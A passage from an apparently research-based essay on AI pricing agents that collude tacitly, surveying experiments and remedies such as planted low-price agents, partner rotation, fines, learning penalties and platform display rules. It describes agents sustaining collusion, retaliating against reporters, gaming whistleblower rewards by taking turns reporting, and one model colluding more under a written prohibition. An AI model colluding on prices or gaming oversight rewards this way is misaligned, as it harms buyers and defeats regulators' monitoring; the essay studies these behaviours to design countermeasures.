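Continued learning restored much of the collusion. In Eschenbaum and colleagues' experiment, agents that kept updating their estimates eventually returned to high profits, even without random experiments. When the new partner also had different costs, each seller ended up capturing 65 to 88 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they changed the partners. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered.

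Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, estimate that collusion takes roughly 40,000 rounds to re-emerge in such studies. That would be more than four years if sellers changed prices every hour, but only four weeks if they changed them every minute. Moving a planted agent to a new market might disrupt coordination again, but someone would have to keep moving it before the others adapted.

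Limiting what the agents could see also helped collusion survive a change of partner. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each agent see only its own last price, the agents colluded mainly in markets with higher costs. Where they colluded, their index was almost the same with a new partner as with the original one, because the restriction had forced them to learn simpler strategies that didn't depend on one partner's behavior. Hiding rivals' prices lowered prices in the language-model markets of Keppo and Bichler, so the same measure might weaken coordination among some agents and make it more durable among others.

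Language models may recover coordination faster because they can use a record of past play without retraining. Luo and colleagues found that language-model agents with a more collusive history tended to keep colluding, or start again, even after an opponent had exploited them. A maverick may therefore succeed temporarily but leave the others willing to collude again.

The same study looked at how sellers would choose among strategies they had already trained. When costs were equal, every type of algorithm tested had at least one equilibrium that led to collusion. Collusion was much weaker among Q-learning agents with unequal costs. A lasting cost difference might therefore be harder to adapt to than an unfamiliar strategy, although a small or low-cost seller isn't reliably a maverick.

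### When varied partners teach cooperation

Meeting many different opponents can also make agents better at cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained models to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each can gain in any single round by defecting. Members of a cartel face the same problem, so cooperation in this game corresponds to collusion in a market.

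Each model played half of its 100-round games against another learning model and the rest against a simple program that cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities, depending on the previous round. The models had to work out from the play what kind of opponent they faced, and they ended up cooperating with one another. When they trained only against another learning model, or received information about their opponent at the start, they ended up defecting.

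The researchers explain this through extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best option but takes most of the benefit. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0. The extorting player always defects after the other defects, and cooperates 60 percent of the time after the other cooperates. The other player then does best by always cooperating, which earns it an average of 1.8 per round and earns the extorting player 3.8. If the other player always defected, it would earn 1.

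A model that had learned to adapt to its opponents was vulnerable to extortion. But when Weis and colleagues trained two extorting models against each other, each made the other more cooperative. A planted agent that adapts during play could likewise learn that going along with a high price is its best option, even if its rivals keep most of the profit.

According to the partial-cartel calculations, the other sellers have a reason to coordinate around a permanent maverick, but this experiment is weak evidence that they would learn to do so. Its games had only two players, so no group could coordinate around another player. The models also met a wide range of random strategies, whereas a maverick with one fixed rule adds little variety. The finding is a greater concern for the steady flow of newcomers that Idowu and colleagues recommend, because agents that learn in such a market would practise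 cooperating with strangers.

### Buying, fighting or resetting the agent

The other sellers don't have to adapt to a divergent agent if they can get rid of it. In Lee's four-seller market, if an agent that charges 1.33 joined the three sellers already coordinating at the monopoly price, the four would together earn about 0.37 more per round. The rivals could use part of this gain to buy the agent or pay its operator to change it. In Darai's laboratory markets, the sellers who undercut the others received the most takeover offers. An impatient agent might accept a larger market share instead.

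The rivals could also start a price war and hope that the operator gives up. If all three cut their prices to cost, they earn nothing, and under the demand rule the agent's profit falls from 0.141 per round to 0.027. The agent still earns a profit on its sales because some buyers prefer its product, but this might not cover its overheads. Each rival earns 0.099 less per round during the war and 0.102 more per round afterwards if the agent joins the cartel. If we ignore discounting, the rivals recover their lost profit once the restored cartel has lasted about as long as the war did.

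Buyers benefit while the price war lasts. If the rivals believe the operator will never give up, they have no reason to start one, so secure long-term funding could deter them. A subsidy with a known end date would encourage them.

Exclusion requires control over something the agent needs, such as the networks that Boost Mobile rents from its competitors. An automated market might also exclude an agent by mistake. Idowu and colleagues propose, among other sanctions, a trust score that determines which agents get the most valuable trades, with permanent exclusion for repeat offenders. A planted agent behaves unusually by design, and if its rivals can lower its score by complaining, they could use the sanction against it.

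The operator can also change the agent without pressure from rivals. In the four-seller market, raising its price from 1.33 to the monopoly level would increase its profit by more than 40 percent if the others returned to that level too. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, and that a version with 1 percent of its parameters changed might escape a penalty imposed on its predecessor. An owner could likewise replace a planted agent with a more cooperative version under the same name. A regulator could more easily check the prices the agent posts than establish whether it is still the same program.

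### False reports and false mavericks

An agent that earns a reward for reporting collusion may learn to accuse innocent competitors. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for a confirmed report and loses 1 for a rejected one. False reports gain reward on average if the overseer wrongly confirms more than one in eleven of them. A higher penalty for rejected reports would discourage false accusations, but also honest reports from agents that aren't certain.

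Idowu and colleagues warn that several agents could also exploit the reward together by colluding and then taking turns reporting one another. Suppose four sellers collude until they have earned a total of 3 more than they would have under competition. One of them then reports the rest and collects a reward of 10, while the other three pay fines of 2 each. The group gains 7 overall and can start again with a different reporter. To make this unprofitable, the reward would have to be less than 3, which may be too little to persuade anyone to betray a more profitable cartel.

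Reports are also hard to verify. No reliable record shows whether a high price results from collusion, and agents that have never communicated leave no obvious equivalent of the emails a human whistleblower might produce. An agent may even collude without any internal representation of the arrangement that it could report. Idowu and colleagues also warn that colluding agents may learn to retaliate against those that report them. They don't test these warnings, so it is unclear how often such gaming would occur.

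A seller might also imitate a maverick to qualify for a subsidy. A regulator that subsidized the cheapest seller could pay a follower, such as DeepSeek in Lee's markets, for the slight undercutting it already does. Requiring a price close to the competitive level would solve this, but the regulator would have to estimate that level and keep checking the seller's price.

### Secrecy, rotation and random timing

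In laboratory experiments, secrecy seemed to matter in Li and Plott's auction but not in Normann and Sternberg's markets. Even if its identity were hidden, a seller that posts 1.33 in every round would soon give itself away. Hiding identities might also backfire with agents that adapt during play, since the models in Weis and colleagues' experiment learned to cooperate only when they had to work out who they were facing.

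*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tests rotation more directly. Four learning agents sold in two-seller markets. In some runs each agent kept the same partner throughout, and in others the researchers re-paired the agents at random about every 50 rounds. Over 8,000 rounds of training, the index averaged 0.27 higher with permanent partners and was higher in all 20 comparisons.

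How long the benefit of rotation lasted depended on whether the agents could see their rivals' prices. When they could, the difference at the end of training was 0.15, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When they couldn't, it was 0.52. Those agents couldn't notice or punish a price cut, so the threat of punishment can't explain their high prices. Changing partners may have stopped their errors from moving together, as they do in the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza describe, but the evidence for this explanation is incomplete.

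Learning against several rivals may matter more than changing them often. In a follow-up test with a simpler learner, having one permanent rival raised the index by 0.23 compared with full rotation, while having about three raised it by only 0.05, though the second figure is uncertain.

Rotation didn't help with every language model. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 earned less when the researchers changed their partners every round, at least when the models couldn't see their rival's price. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B stayed close to monopoly profits with or without rotation. Arslan and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't show rotation is an effective or costless remedy. Rotation is also impractical where location determines who competes with whom, as with petrol stations.

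These results seem to conflict with those of Weis and colleagues, who found that varied partners promoted cooperation. Memory may explain the difference, because the pricing agents in the rotation experiment used a small table based on the last round, whereas the models in the prisoner's dilemma could use the whole game to work out whom they were facing. Rotation may therefore work on simple learners but fail on more capable ones. Rotating a maverick among markets would be a closer test of the remedy, but neither experiment did this.

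Random timing is meant to stop the other sellers from behaving well only when they expect scrutiny, or from waiting until a planted agent leaves. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits to prevent the first problem but don't test them. Gal suggests that a government keep the length of a subsidy secret, which addresses the second.

Making a planted seller's prices unpredictable may do little more to lower the average price. Suppose the agent in Lee's market charges 1.33 in half of all rounds and the monopoly price of 2.05 in the other half. If the other three sellers know the schedule, they can charge 1.55 in the low-price rounds and 2.05 in the rest, and the average price of all four sellers is 1.77. If the agent chooses at random each round and the others have to set one price in advance, their best common price under the demand rule is about 1.76, and the average falls only to 1.74.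 If the agent always charges 1.33, the average is 1.49.

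## What divergent agents cost, and how they compare with other remedies

A divergent agent that charges the competitive price gives up much less in profit than it saves buyers, at least in Lee's four-seller market. An agent that prices at cost is far more expensive and could drive other sellers out of the market. Several other remedies have brought simulated prices closer to the competitive level, but they require a way to detect collusion, access to the other agents' learning, or control over what buyers see.

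### What the operator gives up

The table compares four situations with a full cartel, in which all four sellers charge 2.05 and each earn 0.201 per round. The buyers' gain follows from the demand rule and includes the benefit to people who wouldn't have bought at the cartel's price.

| Situation | Agent's profit | Change from cartel profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent charges 1.50, others stay at 2.05 | 0.342 | +0.141 | 0.23 |
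| Agent charges 1.33, others coordinate at 1.55 | 0.141 | −0.060 | 0.52 |
| All four compete at 1.33 | 0.082 | −0.120 | 0.66 |
| Agent charges its cost of 1.00, others coordinate at 1.40 | 0 | −0.201 | 0.76 |

These amounts are per potential buyer. If the product costs $1 to supply and 10,000 people consider buying it each day, an operator that commits to a price of $1.33 gives up about $220,000 a year compared with staying in the cartel, while buyers gain $1.9 million. An operator that prices at cost gives up about $730,000 a year compared with staying in the cartel, or $300,000 compared with ordinary competition.

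A price cut to 1.50 is profitable until the other sellers respond. If they took ten rounds to react, the extra profit would offset the losses from almost twelve rounds of full competition afterwards. Calvano's algorithms reacted in the next round, so a price cut would earn little extra profit against them. Lee's language models mostly didn't respond to small price cuts once they had settled, so an agent that arrived after that point might stay profitable for longer.

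After the other three sellers respond, the operator that charges 1.33 still earns more than it would in a competitive market. It needs a subsidy only because joining the cartel would pay better. That incentive persists because the other sellers can keep coordinating around the agent and would welcome it back, so the subsidy would have to be permanent, or at least have no known end date.

A large customer might fund the agent. If all buyers benefit in proportion to what they buy, a customer making more than about 12 percent of purchases would gain more than the 0.060 a round needed to keep the agent at 1.33. Smaller buyers would have to share the cost, and each would be better off letting the others pay. A regulator with public money is therefore the more likely source of funding in consumer markets. Mexico's state milk company shows that governments sometimes fund low prices for years, although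 at a much higher cost per unit sold.

### When a low price drives out other sellers

If an agent charges 1.33, its rivals can still earn at least 0.082 each, so it doesn't threaten any seller that could survive normal competition. An agent that charges 1.00 leaves its rivals about 0.05, even if they never coordinated.

If each seller also had overheads of 0.06 per round, all four could survive under competition, but with one agent pricing at cost, the other three would lose money. If one of those three left, the remaining two would earn about 0.057 each, still too little to cover their overheads. If a second left, the last rival would earn 0.069, enough to cover them. If the subsidy then ended, the market would have two sellers instead of four, and the competitive price would be 1.47 instead of 1.33.

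Predatory pricing law addresses this danger, but it mostly targets firms that intend to profit later from their low prices. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision requires proof that a seller charged less than an appropriate measure of its costs and had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses through higher prices. A planted agent that never raises its price would give its operator no such prospect, but an operator that could end the arrangement after its rivals had left would be in a weaker legal position, because it could then raise prices.

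European law on predatory pricing applies only to dominant firms but doesn't require proof that they could recover their losses. Under the EU court's 1991 *AKZO* judgment, a dominant firm's prices are presumed unlawful if they are below average variable cost, the cost per unit that rises and falls with output. Prices above that level but below average total cost are unlawful if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Under the same judgment, a 50 percent market share is evidence of dominance in most cases. An agent that charged 1.00 in Lee's market would make more than 60 percent of all sales, so its operator might have to show that it wasn't trying to eliminate a competitor. A European government would usually also need the Commission's approval to subsidise a single firm.

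Charging the competitive price avoids most of these problems. It gives buyers about two-thirds of the benefit of pricing at cost and loses less than a third as much profit.

### Warnings and fines

The most direct alternative is to punish coordination. In *Institutional AI*, pairs of language models each ran a firm and chose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by each leaving one product to the other. The researchers rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome.

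The experiment included 90 games without enforcement, 90 in which the prompt prohibited collusion, and 90 in which a separate program monitored the market. This program looked for suspicious patterns in the firms' output and issued warnings. If the patterns continued, it fined firms between 35 and 100 percent of a round's profit and eventually suspended them from the market.

| Average collusion rating | No enforcement | Written prohibition | Outside enforcement |
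|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use the same model | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Firms use models from different developers | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |
| All games | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of games with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement reduced the average rating for all six combinations of models, but mixing developers did not reduce ratings. The highest rating without enforcement was 3.60, from a mixed pair, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When each was paired with a copy of itself, the ratings were 2.93 and 2.80, respectively.

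The written prohibition barely changed the average, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Yet the same model charged only slightly more than cost when Keppo and colleagues told it to avoid collusion. The different markets may explain the different results. A seller can avoid collusion by cutting its price, but it is less obvious what a firm should do when it chooses quantities of two products. A prohibition takes almost no effort to try, but a regulator can't assume that it will work in a new setting.

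The enforcement result is strong, though the rating doesn't measure prices. Two firms that each made half of the monopoly quantity of both products would score 0, even though buyers would pay the monopoly price. The firms' total profit fell by 16 percent, but the fines may account for part of that. The program also had to intervene in 81 of the 90 games, and it imposed 427 fines.

Fines deter collusion if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least as large as the gain. In the four-seller market, collusion adds 0.12 to each seller's profit per round. If a regulator detects it one time in four, the penalty has to be at least 0.48 for each round of collusion, or about six rounds of competitive profit. Idowu and colleagues point out that a regulator that detects coordination among AI agents may still be unable to establish which agent caused it, and that overly broad fines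 can discourage legitimate cooperation.

Garra tested a penalty that doesn't require identifying a culprit. It reduced a seller's profit according to how far, and for how long, prices had exceeded the competitive level. The agents saw only the reduced profit, not the reason for it. Under the profit-first instructions, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51, close to the competitive price of 1.47. A written warning about monitoring lowered it only to 1.58. In the last 50 rounds, the penalty averaged less than 5 percent of profit, so it didn't have to stay large to keep prices down.

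The random entrant in the same study lowered the price further, to 1.33. Garra still considers changing incentives more practical, because an entrant has to be a real seller and takes customers from the others. The agents colluded only weakly to begin with, so the study can't show which remedy would work better against a strong cartel.

### Changing how the agents learn

A regulator with access to the pricing programs could build a penalty for high prices into their learning. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, simulated two Q-learning platforms that each charged both buyers and sellers. When users strongly preferred a platform with many other users, the collusion index was above 0.7, even though the platforms placed almost no value on future profit. The researchers then reduced the reward for any price above the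 average of the two platforms' prices. A modest penalty lowered the index to about 0.3, and a larger one could push it below zero.

If both platforms charge the same high price, neither is above the average, so neither pays the penalty. The penalty therefore seems to work by discouraging a platform from raising its price first. If one platform goes from 1.50 to 2.05 while the other stays at 1.50, the average is 1.775 and the first is penalised for the 0.275 above it. A cartel that already charges a uniform high price might be unaffected. Chica and colleagues acknowledge that the approach also depends on regulators enforcing it.

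Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, penalised retaliation instead of high prices. Their method compares how an agent behaves after a rival's price cut with how it behaves otherwise. Suppose an agent choosing between a high and a low price normally charges the high one 90 percent of the time, but only 20 percent of the time after a price cut. That is a shift of 70 percentage points, so its retaliation score is 0.70. The method multiplies this score by a chosen penalty strength and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

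Penalising retaliation isn't enough, because two agents could always charge the monopoly price without threatening each other. The researchers therefore fed each agent invented experiences in which it cut its price and nobody responded. Together, the two measures reduced the index from 0.88 to 0.003 in Calvano's two-seller market and brought both prices almost exactly to the competitive level. The penalty alone had a partial effect, and the invented experiences alone had almost none. With three sellers, a stronger penalty also brought the index close to zero.

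This result is much better than any single divergent agent has achieved in these markets, but it requires changing how every seller's program learns. Firms would have little reason to agree to that, since it removes their extra profit. The mathematical guarantee covers only two sellers and collusion that depends on punishment. It is unclear how the method would apply to language models, which mostly don't learn by updating a table of rewards. Language models also differ from one another in how they respond to price cuts. Fish's agents tended to follow a rival's cut with a much smaller one of their own, which is consistent with mild punishment, while Lee's mostly ignored cuts once prices had settled.

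### Changing what buyers see

An online marketplace can influence prices without changing the sellers' pricing algorithms, because it decides which offers to display. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give cheaper sellers more exposure. The simplest rule displays only the cheapest seller. Their simulations suggest that the benefits may depend on more elaborate rules that consider past behaviour and don't treat all sellers equally. Such rules make it harder for the algorithms to share the profit by taking turns winning customers.

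Sivachandran and Paleja moved agents trained under these rules to an ordinary market. The index there was 0.07 after training with the simple rule and 0.04 after training with the rule that considers past prices. The 0.07 figure makes the result look better for buyers than it was, because one seller charged 1.45 but the other charged 1.72, which put the average price well above the competitive level of 1.47.

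Displaying a single seller also leaves buyers with less choice. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, instead trained a platform to set a maximum price and display every seller below it. The two Q-learning sellers, limited to five prices, ended up charging about 1.24, the lowest of the five that covered their cost of 1.00. Under the demand rule, buyers gained about 0.94 per round at that price, compared with 0.72 at the ordinary competitive price and 0.33 at the monopoly price.

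A fixed maximum price fails when costs rise. If the product costs 1.38 to supply and the platform hides every offer above 1.24, no seller can be displayed and make a profit, so nobody buys anything. Brero and colleagues made the rule more robust by letting the maximum depend on current prices and by adding random prices during training. The platform could then allow higher prices when costs were higher while still limiting collusion. A planted agent with a fixed price has the same weakness and would need to adjust its price when costs change.

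### Paying the first seller to defect

*Combating Algorithmic Collusion* (Banerjee, 2023) proposes guaranteeing the profit of a seller that cuts its price, even if a price war follows. This relies on ordinary sellers' desire for profit, so nobody has to design or supervise a divergent agent.

Sellers might learn to stage price wars and take turns collecting the guarantee. Suppose the guarantee is the cartel profit of 0.201 per round. The four sellers raise their prices together, one cuts its price, and the others "punish" it by returning to 1.33. Each seller then earns 0.082, and the platform pays the price-cutter the 0.12 shortfall each round for as long as the guarantee lasts. The next time, a different seller cuts its price.

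A staged price war would earn the four sellers 0.45 in total, less than the 0.80 they would earn in a stable cartel. But if the guarantee has made a stable cartel impossible, the staged war would still be worthwhile, because ordinary competition earns them only 0.33. Buyers would still get competitive prices most of the time, so whoever funds the guarantee would bear most of the loss. A platform could limit that loss by capping how long it pays, but too short a guarantee wouldn't protect a seller that really wanted to break up a cartel.

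### Where a divergent agent has an advantage

The table shows what each remedy achieved and what it requires. The results aren't directly comparable, because the markets and agents differ and the last row is a calculation rather than an experiment.

| Remedy | Effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and fines (*Institutional AI*) | Severe collusion fell from 50% to 6% of games | Reliable detection and the power to fine |
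| Deduction from profit (Garra) | Price fell from 1.73 to 1.51 | An estimate of the competitive price and control over sellers' profit |
| Penalty on above-average prices (Chica and colleagues) | Index fell from above 0.7 to about 0.3 | Access to every seller's learning program |
| Penalty on retaliation and invented experiences (Sivachandran and Paleja) | Index fell from 0.88 to 0.003 | Access to every seller's learning program |
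| Maximum price for display (Brero and colleagues) | Price fell to about 1.24 | A platform that controls what buyers see |
| One agent committed to 1.33 | Average price falls from 2.05 to 1.49 | Enough capacity and lasting funding |

Using a divergent agent doesn't require proof of collusion. If the market was already competitive, an agent that charges 1.33 changes nothing and costs its operator nothing, whereas a fine would punish innocent sellers. This helps when nobody can tell whether high prices come from threats, coupled learning or sellers that have stopped looking for a better price.

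The agent also doesn't need access to the other sellers' programs, so a regulator could use it against firms that keep their software secret. Display rules share both of these advantages and may achieve more, but they need a marketplace where one platform controls the offers, which petrol stations and mobile networks don't have. There, the realistic alternatives to a divergent agent are mostly fines and ordinary new competitors.

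Someone still has to estimate the competitive price. If the regulator sets the agent's price at 1.60 by mistake, the other three sellers do best by charging about 1.69, and the average price falls only to 1.67. If it sets the price too low, it may drive out efficient sellers. A rule that follows the market can't replace an estimate of the competitive price, because an agent that undercuts its rivals by a few cents can help keep prices high, and one that never settles on a price can push prices above the monopoly level.

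A divergent agent is least effective when the other sellers can profitably coordinate without it. Fines and changes to how sellers learn act on all of them at once, while a single divergent agent leaves the rest free to form a partial cartel. A divergent agent is also a poor choice when the sellers have to cooperate on other tasks, because it may disrupt that cooperation as well as the collusion. Gal, who proposed the subsidised disruptor, describes her own remedies as partial and warns that some other proposals for limiting algorithmic coordination might strengthen it.
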